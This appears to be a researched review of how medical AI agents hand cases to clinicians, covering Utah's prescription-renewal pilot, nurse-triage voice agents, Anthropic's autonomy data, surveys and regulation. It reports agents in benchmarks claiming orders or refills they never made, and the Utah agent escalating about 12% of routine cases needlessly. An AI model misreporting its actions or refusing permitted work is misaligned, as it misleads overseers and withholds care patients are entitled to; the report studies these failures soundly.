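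Written cases also remove much of what a doctor could add, because the facts are already on the page and the doctor can't examine the patient, phone her or notice that she seems confused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies have used static written cases or structured tasks. Even in the g-AMIE study, supervisors complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate her care. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that many medical tasks depend on physical procedures.

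Finally, a clinician has authority that the agent lacks. A duty doctor can make an exception to the clinic's rules, admit a patient to hospital, or agree with a patient to accept a risk. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied to the *JAMA* essay that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. The doctor's authority is a good reason for some cases to reach one even when the agent's diagnosis is probably right, but it doesn't make the doctor's judgement more accurate. LaRocco and colleagues warn that liability can fall on clinicians who can't realistically oversee the system. A doctor who signs off without the time or information to check the case adds little protection for the patient.

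### What a handoff should contain

A doctor can't check everything an agent did. Kantor points out that an agent's output may result from hundreds of model calls whose content the user never sees. The handoff therefore has to be limited to what the doctor needs to make a decision and find mistakes.

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October 2026 a patient asks the imaginary clinic to renew her ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can raise potassium. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The agent finds a high potassium result from Monday, and the patient mentions she has fainted. The agent sends the duty doctor the following handoff, marked urgent.

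*Illustration: the patient, the results and the clinic's rules are invented.*

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Please renew my ramipril. I fainted on Tuesday but feel fine now." |
| Reason for escalation | Potassium above the clinic's limit, and a recent faint. Both are fixed triggers. |
| Evidence | Potassium 6.1 on 5 October (normal range 3.5 to 5.3), and 4.6 in March. Ramipril 10 mg daily. No recent heart tracing found. Results from other hospitals not visible. |
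| Actions taken | Read her medicines and blood results. Sent the clinic's standard message telling her to call an ambulance if she faints again or has chest pain. |
| Current state | No renewal drafted or issued. She has not opened the message, and nobody has spoken to her. She has five tablets left. |
| Suggested next step | Phone her now. Decide whether she needs emergency assessment today and whether to stop the ramipril. |

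The patient's own words should come with the summary because a summary can leave out an important detail. In one g-AMIE case, the system missed pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to doubt it. For the same reason, each piece of evidence should link to its source in the record.

The list of actions should come from the software's log, not the model's account of what it did. The PhysicianBench and PatientAgentBench results showed that an agent may report an order or a refill request it never made. If the handoff above had included a call to the patient that no one had made, the doctor might have left her case until the afternoon.

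The doctor uses the reason for escalation to decide what to check. If a fixed trigger caused the escalation, the case may be serious even if the agent understood it perfectly. If the agent escalated because two records listed different doses, the doctor would start with the dose. The current state shows what has been done and what hasn't, which keeps a second person from repeating a step, such as issuing the prescription.

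Hospital staff often use a similar format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that its routine use improves patient safety. SBAR covers most of the same information, but it has no separate heading for actions that software has already taken. The six parts here are based on how agents fail, and a clinic would still have to test whether they help doctors make better decisions. The clinic should also keep the parts short, since g-AMIE's supervisors spent much of their effort cutting down long notes.

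### Whether to show the agent's recommendation

The suggested next step is the part most likely to mislead. Suppose a doctor reaches the right decision 75% of the time without seeing a recommendation, 90% of the time after seeing a correct one and 45% after seeing a wrong one. If the agent's recommendation is wrong with probability *e*, showing it gives an accuracy of

90(1 − *e*) + 45*e* = 90 − 45*e* percent,

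which is above 75% only when *e* is below one in three. If the agent is wrong in 10% of all cases, showing every recommendation would raise accuracy to 85.5%. But if it is wrong in 40% of the cases it escalates, showing the recommendation in those cases would lower accuracy to 72%. The same advice can therefore help across a clinic's whole workload and do harm in the cases that reach a doctor. (The figures are invented, and doctors would probably score below 75% on hard cases, which would make advice more useful.)

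The reason for escalation helps indicate how large *e* is. When a fixed trigger sends the case, the agent may well be right, so the system has less reason to hide its recommendation. When the agent has rarely met such a case, LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to withhold the recommendation makes more sense. Either way, the doctor needs to know the facts and how urgent the case is immediately. The agent in the example should put "phone her now" at the top. If it also suspects that damaged blood cells have distorted the potassium result, it should not open with "probably a false alarm", because a busy doctor might stop reading there.

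A clinic could also ask doctors to record their own view before they see the agent's. Xuhai Xu, a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, says that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, and that a language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect on physicians. These findings appear to come from a study of skin diagnosis described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. A fluent explanation may therefore make a wrong recommendation harder for doctors to reject.

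Everett and colleagues' results give less support to having doctors wait to see the AI's opinion. Overall scores didn't differ significantly between doctors who saw it before giving their own opinion and those who saw it after, and those who saw it first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so doctors could do well by deferring to it. Doctors who gave their own opinion first still benefited from the AI's, with scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rising in 52 cases after they saw it and falling in 12. They took about a minute longer per case than the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

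Asking the doctor first can also bias the AI. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. The doctor may then mistake a repetition of her own opinion for confirmation. To prevent this, the software should save the agent's recommendation before the doctor enters anything and show her that version later.

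## Agents in use with real patients and users

Researchers can plant a warning sign in a simulated case and check whether the agent hands the case over. With real patients, a clinic usually learns that a case needed a clinician only when a clinician reviews it, so evidence from live use depends on who reviews which cases. In the first phase of Utah's prescription-renewal programme, doctors review every case.

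### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since 2024, Utah has been able to temporarily waive particular rules while a company tests an AI product. Michelle Mello of Stanford writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the state doesn't enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, the company behind the renewal agent, as long as the company keeps to a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

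Patients use the agent online. After a patient confirms that she is in Utah, the agent reviews her prescription history and asks clinical questions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. The agent can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, including psychiatric drugs and birth control, but not injectables, ADHD drugs or pain drugs.

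The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, sets out the agent's limits. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Before each renewal, it must verify the drug, ask about new side effects and whether the drug still works, and check for allergies and interactions.

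The agent must escalate to a physician if a case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review at any time. According to the state's data sheet, which Human Progress quotes, the patient then gets a telehealth appointment with a human.

That human is a physician licensed in Utah, but not necessarily the patient's own. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't tell a patient's regular doctor about a renewal and leaves that to the patient. The company does send the renewal to Surescripts, a network that updates the medication history available to other record systems. The doctor who takes an escalated case may therefore know the patient only through their answers to the agent's questions.

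Only the later phases of the programme involve autonomous prescribing, although the whole programme is widely described that way. In phase one, a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which is level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy. In phase two, the agent issues the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards, which would be A3. In phase three, clinicians check a random sample of renewals. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

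In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The next table shows the percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* as cases per 1,000.

| Agent's decision | Reviewing physician's view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommend renewal | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
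| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought the agent was too cautious | 87 |

The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. If the reviewing physician was always right, 258 of the 1,000 cases needed a human. The agent escalated 193 of these but would have renewed the other 65, about a quarter. The agreement rate was high despite these misses because most requests were suitable for renewal. The agent also unnecessarily escalated 87 of the other 742 cases, or about 12%.

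A quarter probably overstates the share of cases needing a human that the agent missed. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Counting only the remaining 3% as misses gives 22 cases per 1,000, or about 10% of the cases that needed a human. However, the second physician did not review the 655 cases where the first had no objection. Doing so might have produced new objections, so the 97% figure is biased in the agent's favour.

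A physician made the decision before anything reached the pharmacy, so these misses were errors in the agent's recommendations, not wrong prescriptions. The figures have serious limits because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing and the sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state has since started an independent review.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the physician had no more reason to object than the agent did. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The memo compares the benefits of that access with the information US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.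 The comparison is fair because an agent without the full record may be no worse informed than a telehealth doctor. But as Qian's argument about identical-looking patients showed, neither of them can tell apart two patients who differ only in a record they can't see.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs after the overly cautious escalations. State officials, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Unless the agent has new information, a looser threshold will probably turn some of the 193 justified escalations into renewals, along with some of the 87 unnecessary ones. The state would need to publish both counts after each adjustment to show whether the change was worthwhile.

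### Safety reports and criticism in Utah

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its agent and the physicians disagreed as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users.

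The benefits are still unknown. Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that Utah would track whether patients got their drugs on time and kept taking them, along with access, satisfaction, safety and cost. The state scheduled most of these measurements for later phases. After three months it had only anecdotes, such as accounts of how convenient it was that the service works at night and in several languages.

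In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and they argued that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused because physicians were already reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address renewals that the agent will later issue before anyone reviews them. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

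In *JAMA Health Forum*, Mello criticises the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability if the agent's errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's summary. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but insurance alone doesn't settle who is responsible. Mello also warns of "scope creep", where a vendor significantly changes a product after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the product faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs once it has shown the system is safe, possibly including some of the injectables it left out as a precaution.

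Accounts of the review process in phase two differ. The state's letter requires clinicians to review prescriptions soon after the agent issues them, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If clinicians review every renewal, they will find missed escalations only after the agent has issued the prescriptions. A 10% sample would leave most missed escalations undetected.

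Becker's Hospital Review described another test at the launch, in which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the agent took over that class. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence, or 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. A clean result can rule out an agent with a higher error rate than that, but it can't show that serious errors are rare enough for a drug that millions of people take.

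### Voice agents at Duke and San Diego

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina uses an AI agent to answer the phone line where patients report symptoms to nurses. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that the institute was extending the agent to all eight locations. In a pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

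The share of calls that went to nurses fell from 75% to 26% in a pilot of Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health, according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). Sage collects information from callers and filters out non-clinical requests, such as scheduling, so that nurses can concentrate on patients with side effects and complications. Duke expects to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year. Yesil doesn't give the number of calls in the pilot or any safety outcome, and warns that fewer calls to nurses don't show that clinical decisions are safer.

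For example, suppose 1,000 patients call, and 50 of them have a symptom that a nurse should hear about the same day. Two versions of the agent each send 260 calls directly to nurses. The first includes all 50 urgent callers, while the second includes only 40 and books routine appointments for the other ten. Both versions reduce the nurses' share of calls to 26% and save the same amount of time, so a report of calls and hours would be identical for both.

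This mistake is especially dangerous for cancer patients. Someone having chemotherapy might call to move an appointment and add that she feels a bit hot. A scheduling system would treat this as an administrative call, but during chemotherapy even a low fever can be a sign of a life-threatening infection. The agent has to detect a remark that isn't part of the request, as the renewal agent does when a patient mentions fainting.

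The agent could also make the line safer. If nurses spend less time on appointments, they may reach urgent callers sooner, and the old system presumably missed some of those callers too. Duke could test this by comparing how long urgent callers wait for a nurse before and after the change. It could also check how many of the callers the agent did not pass to a nurse went to an emergency department within a few days.

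Sage may soon make harder decisions elsewhere, as Ellipsis Health has announced a partnership to add clinical triage protocols from the company Clearstep. Sorting administrative calls from clinical ones is easier than deciding how urgent a symptom is, so results from Duke's pilot wouldn't necessarily apply to a version that does both.

At UC San Diego Health, a voice agent phones patients before a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the upper digestive tract, and uses their health records to give instructions on preparation and medicines. It also identifies patients who need a nurse, and nurses make the follow-up calls that require more specific information. The executive nursing leader said that fewer patients missed their appointments or cancelled late during a pilot of several weeks, but gave no figures.

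This measures attendance, not whether the agent flagged the right patients. But the setting offers some protection that a renewal service lacks. If the agent fails to flag a patient who has misunderstood her blood thinner instructions, staff still see her before the procedure and can ask about them. A patient whose prescription an agent wrongly renews may not see anyone for three months.

Systems that take a history and suggest a diagnosis have so far produced less evidence of this kind. The AMIE studies described earlier used simulated consultations. The trial of the chatbot that prepared real patients for a specialist's consultation included only people who were already going to see a specialist, so it couldn't test whether the chatbot would refer patients when they needed it.

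### Prescribing with a physician's veto

A physician can also control an algorithm by vetoing its decisions instead of approving them. In the daGOAT trial, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, an algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed a drug to prevent graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's own tissues. A physician could veto the prescription. The drug suppresses the immune system, so both giving it and withholding it carry risks.

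LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. They cite a 2023 review of AI for medication in primary care that found no studies at the higher levels of autonomy. Even daGOAT, as they describe it, is closer to a fixed workflow than to an agent that chooses its own steps.

If the physician doesn't respond, the patient waits when the clinic requires approval but gets the drug when the physician only has a veto. Neither default is always safer, because a preventive drug can arrive too late and an unnecessary one can cause an infection. The off-switch game resembles approval more than a veto, so its result doesn't apply to a system that goes ahead when the human is too busy to respond.

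A veto also differs from escalation in that the physician can intervene in any case, not only those the algorithm flags as difficult. This protects patients from an overconfident algorithm, provided the physician looks closely enough to notice its mistakes.

Researchers can learn little from the number of vetoes alone about whether physicians catch wrong prescriptions. Suppose physicians veto two prescriptions out of 100. They may have caught every error, or ten prescriptions may have been wrong and they missed eight, perhaps because of automation bias. Researchers can find out only by having someone else review the prescriptions or by following what happened to the patients. A single patient's outcome can still mislead, since a patient who stays well after a veto might have stayed well on the drug too.

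### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Software developers use agents on a much larger scale than clinics do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. Many of them took place through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each of its actions or let it act without approval. Claude Code can stop to ask the user a question, and the user can interrupt it at any point.

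Anthropic compared how often Claude stopped to ask a question with how often users interrupted it, across about 500,000 sessions. Both became more common as the user's goal became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026).

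Summaries of the study often say that Claude asks "more than twice as often", but they differ on what they are comparing. On the most complex goals, Claude asks more than twice as often as users interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that it also asks more than twice as often on those goals as on the simplest ones. Only the second comparison shows that Claude adjusts to the difficulty of the task, because the first could also be true of an agent that asked equally often about everything.

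New users let Claude Code proceed automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may give it harder tasks, or people who dislike working this way may stop using it.

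A similar pattern appears among companies that use Anthropic's models through its API. Humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step of a task with hundreds of steps is impractical, so people may supervise individual steps least on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to go wrong. A doctor overseeing an agent that manages long-term treatment could face the same problem.

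Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session also fell, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than a fall in interventions alone, because results improved at the same time. Duke could make a similar case by publishing patients' outcomes alongside the fall in nurse calls.

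METR estimated from laboratory tests that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In ordinary use, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and have no real consequences.

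The developer measured its own product and used Claude to estimate how risky the agents' actions were. The data also can't show whether Claude stopped to ask at the right moments, or whether stopping in 16.4% of turns was too often or too rarely. To find out, someone would have to examine the turns in which it carried on.

The results apply to medicine only in part. When Claude Code asks a question, the person who answers usually has authority over the software and can often test or undo a change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible. A patient can answer a question about her symptoms, but she can't be expected to recognise and interrupt a dangerous prescription renewal. A medical agent that turned to its user as Claude Code does would ask the patient for clarification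 in cases that should go to a doctor.

### Counting the cases that nobody reviewed

Live use reveals things that a simulation can't. The physicians in Utah saw the actual mix of requests, 28% of which the agent escalated, and Anthropic could watch people grow used to an agent over months. Live use also exposes a system to changes that nobody planned for. Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite a hospital program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, adding work that a test on older records would not have predicted.

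The number of missed escalations is the hardest figure to get from live use. Clinicians see the cases that an agent hands over, so a clinic can easily count the unnecessary escalations. Suppose an agent escalates 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors agree with 90 of those escalations. That 90% agreement rate doesn't show how many of the other 900 cases also needed a doctor. If ten did, the agent caught 90% of the cases that needed a doctor, but if 90 did, it caught only half.

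A clinic can estimate how many cases an agent should have handed over by having clinicians review a random sample of those it kept, as Utah plans to do in phase three. But serious misses are rare, so a small sample will contain few of them. If an agent kept 10,000 cases and 50 of them needed a doctor, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of the 50. The clinic could then conclude only that the total number of misses was probably between 16 and 116. If just five of the 10,000 cases were dangerous, the sample would have a 59% chance of containing none of them.

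The clinic can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling more cases where a mistake would be serious, such as those involving blood thinners, and correcting for the oversampling when it calculates the total. The reviewers also need information from outside the agent's notes, because a doctor who reads only those notes can't find a symptom the agent never asked about. Phoning even a few of the sampled patients would help.

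Other methods can find some of the cases that a sample misses.

| Method | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm that someone notices and connects to the agent | Patients may not know that the agent made a mistake |
| Follow-up of every patient | Hospital visits and deaths after the agent kept a case | Some patients would have become ill anyway, and some misses do no harm |
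| Invented patients sent through the live system | Missed warning signs, because the testers know the right answer | The invented patients may be easier or harder than real ones |

Utah's report of no serious incidents belongs in the first row. It is mildly reassuring, but a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on a renewed drug might never think to report the agent. A study that followed every patient would need a comparison group, such as similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs, to show whether more of the agent's patients were hospitalized.

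Testing the agent with invented patients would become more useful as physicians review fewer requests. In phase one, a physician sees every request, so the state can count the agent's misses directly. By phase three, most renewals will go to the pharmacy without a physician's review. Testers could then submit invented requests that mention fainting or a recent hospital stay, stop any resulting prescriptions before a pharmacy fills them, and publish how many of the requests the agent escalated.

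## What clinicians, regulators and developers expect

Physicians in Utah checked every prescription renewal that Doctronic's agent recommended, and agreed with most of them. LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs whether they would accept an agent that works without this check, and most said they would not.

### What 136 prescribers would accept

Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, most of the others were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work. Even so, only 23.5% supported letting an agent renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off when the patient had no complex conditions. Support fell to 14% for medically complex patients, and to about 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs.

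The survey then described a safeguard in which the agent stops and sends the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. The strongest answer available, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without this safeguard, was chosen by 67.4%. None of the four answers rejected AI prescribing altogether, so a clinician who opposed it in any form would probably have chosen the same answer as one who would accept it with the safeguard. The result therefore doesn't establish support for agents that have the safeguard. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibrated escalation.

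Respondents also cared whether the agent's confidence was calibrated. They rated safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent with no escalation mechanism. An agent with calibrated escalation scored 3.7 on average and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.1. They therefore considered an uncalibrated escalation mechanism less safe than having none, perhaps because people would trust it, though the survey didn't ask why. The models in Zheng and colleagues' audit would not have met this standard of calibration.

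No single body received a majority of the votes on who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies that include patients together received 59.5%, and AI companies received 5.3%.

The respondents also considered two escalated cases. In one, the agent was unsure because the evidence didn't clearly favour any of several defensible drugs (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, it was unsure because its training data contained few patients like the one in the case (epistemic uncertainty).

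| What the clinician wants to see | Evidence favours no single drug | Patient unlike those in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift between the columns supports LaRocco and colleagues' proposal to withhold recommendations when the agent has rarely encountered similar patients. But fewer than half of the respondents wanted that, and some wrote that they wanted both displays. The survey also measured clinicians' preferences, and the display they prefer may not lead to the best decisions.

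Finally, respondents imagined that a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had newly prescribed. They rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5 in four versions of the story. On average, they held the three organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the two individuals (the clinician and the patient) in every version. The difference was less clear when the agent had reported low confidence and escalated, and the clinician had agreed with it.

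These averages can hide how much responsibility respondents assigned to the clinician. Patients received the lowest rating in every version, although they had consented to the use of the agent. If the clinician gets 4, the patient 1 and each organisation 3, the individuals average 2.5 and the organisations 3, even though respondents hold the clinician most responsible.

When the agent escalated a case, respondents gave the clinician slightly more responsibility (0.16 points) if the agent had reported low rather than high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues infer that clinicians accept more responsibility when uncertainty is acknowledged and they can make a real judgement. The survey can't establish this, because the escalated versions differed from the others in three ways: the agent reported its confidence, it sent the case for review, and the clinician agreed with it.

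Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that the results lean negative because the topic is polarising. The percentages are therefore a weak guide to what US clinicians in general think.

### Larger surveys of physicians and patients

Physicians in China appear much more willing. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 of them in 14 provinces for *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, and 78% expected to be ready to adopt drug-prescribing AI within five years. That question was about future readiness, whereas the US survey asked about prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. When the Chinese physicians had to choose, 66% valued their own autonomy above an AI model's clinical efficacy. The researchers infer that most would want to keep control over the AI's prescriptions.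 The researchers also ran the daGOAT trial, in which physicians could veto an algorithm's prescriptions, so they have an interest in the subject.

The two surveys agree more on which uses should come first. In China, 55% thought deciding whether to continue a current prescription was a suitable first use, and 74% chose situations with standard treatment guidelines. In the US, renewing low-risk drugs was the only use with more than marginal support.

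The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,692 US physicians about AI in general. When they ranked seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put a clear liability framework first. Additional requirements to tell patients about AI use came last on average.

Patients seem to care more about being told when AI is used. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 72% considered it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI. While 81% wanted to know if AI makes a diagnosis, 64% wanted to know even if it does a routine task such as ordering their prescription refills. Only 16% believed that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure.

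Most patients also want a doctor to make the final decision. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. If AI and physicians were equally accurate, 72.9% would want them to diagnose together, with the physician deciding, and 4.4% would want AI to diagnose alone. The patients were a convenience sample surveyed in 2023, before AI agents were common.

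Busch and colleagues also asked patients which kind of mistake they would rather an AI system make. Of those asked, 46.5% preferred a system that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms, 36.3% preferred one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis, and the rest preferred a balance. The question was about diagnosis, but an escalation threshold involves the same trade-off, and patients evidently wouldn't all set it in the same place.

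In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) had 3,000 US adults choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. These choices show what people would give up to have a clinician present, which a survey that simply asks whether they want one doesn't. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI that was as good as one made them 19.1 points more likely to choose a visit, and AI that was better than a specialist made them 32.5 points more likely. People in this experiment therefore valued a clinician about as much as a moderate improvement in the AI. A rash is a fairly minor problem, though, and they might have valued a clinician more for chest pain.

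### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and US federal device law are both binding, but they approach human oversight differently. Neither sets a confidence threshold at which an agent must hand over a case.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

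These provisions give people the power to intervene, but they don't expressly require the agent to ask for help. Article 14 requires a second opinion only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match. A renewal agent with a stop button and a trained supervisor could still fail to escalate a case, because the supervisor can't stop a mistake she doesn't know about. The Act's separate duty to manage risks might still oblige a developer to include an escalation rule.

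The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The later date would probably cover a renewal agent. The EU's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

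US device law already covers software with a medical purpose, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
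- It supports a healthcare professional's decisions.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent that issues renewals itself doesn't appear to meet the last two, because no professional reviews the decision first. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats autonomous agents as devices but has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. However, the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, which is largely up to the states.

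The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions. The FDA labels this guidance nonbinding, and the current version dates from 29 January 2026. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a clinician a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) stresses that this policy doesn't apply in every case, and that the FDA still oversees software that predicts time-critical events. Cooley cites software whose recommendations need a response within 24 hours as another example of what the FDA regulates.

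A handoff that suggests a routine change to a prescription might be exempt from the FDA's device rules, while one that tells the doctor to phone a patient today might not be, although the patient needs the second more. The FDA is concerned that a doctor in a hurry can't properly review the reasons for a recommendation. Cooley objects that the agency's only evidence for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute, but the trials with doctors described earlier are better evidence. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left open when a decision counts as time-critical, so the exact boundary of the exemption is also uncertain.

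The guidance on exemptions covers software for professionals. For software that patients use themselves, the FDA points to its existing device policies. LaRocco and colleagues criticise regulators for concentrating on a model's average performance before release. LaRocco's group wants a record of the agent's confidence and reasoning for each decision, so that an investigator could later check why it kept a case rather than handing it to a clinician.

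H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, is a bill in the US Congress that would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. As a bill, it has no legal force. Its text requires authorisation by both a state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe either as sufficient. It does not require AI to escalate, but a state or the FDA could make that a condition of authorisation. LaRocco and colleagues object that the bill would give AI more autonomy than their requirements or respondents support.

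### What developers ask of agents

Developers' documents rely less on confidence than the clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey would like. OpenAI's guide to building agents recommends planning for human intervention when an agent fails repeatedly, for example when it still can't work out what a customer wants after several attempts. It recommends the same for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds. To avoid needless interruption, the guide suggests overseeing such actions only until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. A clinic would have to decide what evidence justifies that confidence, and a long run without complaints would not be enough.

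OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, weighs the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of stopping to ask. Under the 2025 versions, a model should usually go ahead with a quick task in a conversation and state its assumptions. When it takes actions in the real world, it should be more careful to avoid misunderstandings that cause irreversible harm.

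Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce these delays, such as asking a question while continuing with other work, or making its choices easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

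Under the constitution, Claude should also direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and businesses using Claude can't switch this protection off. This could help a patient with chest pain, but it isn't an escalation to a clinician.

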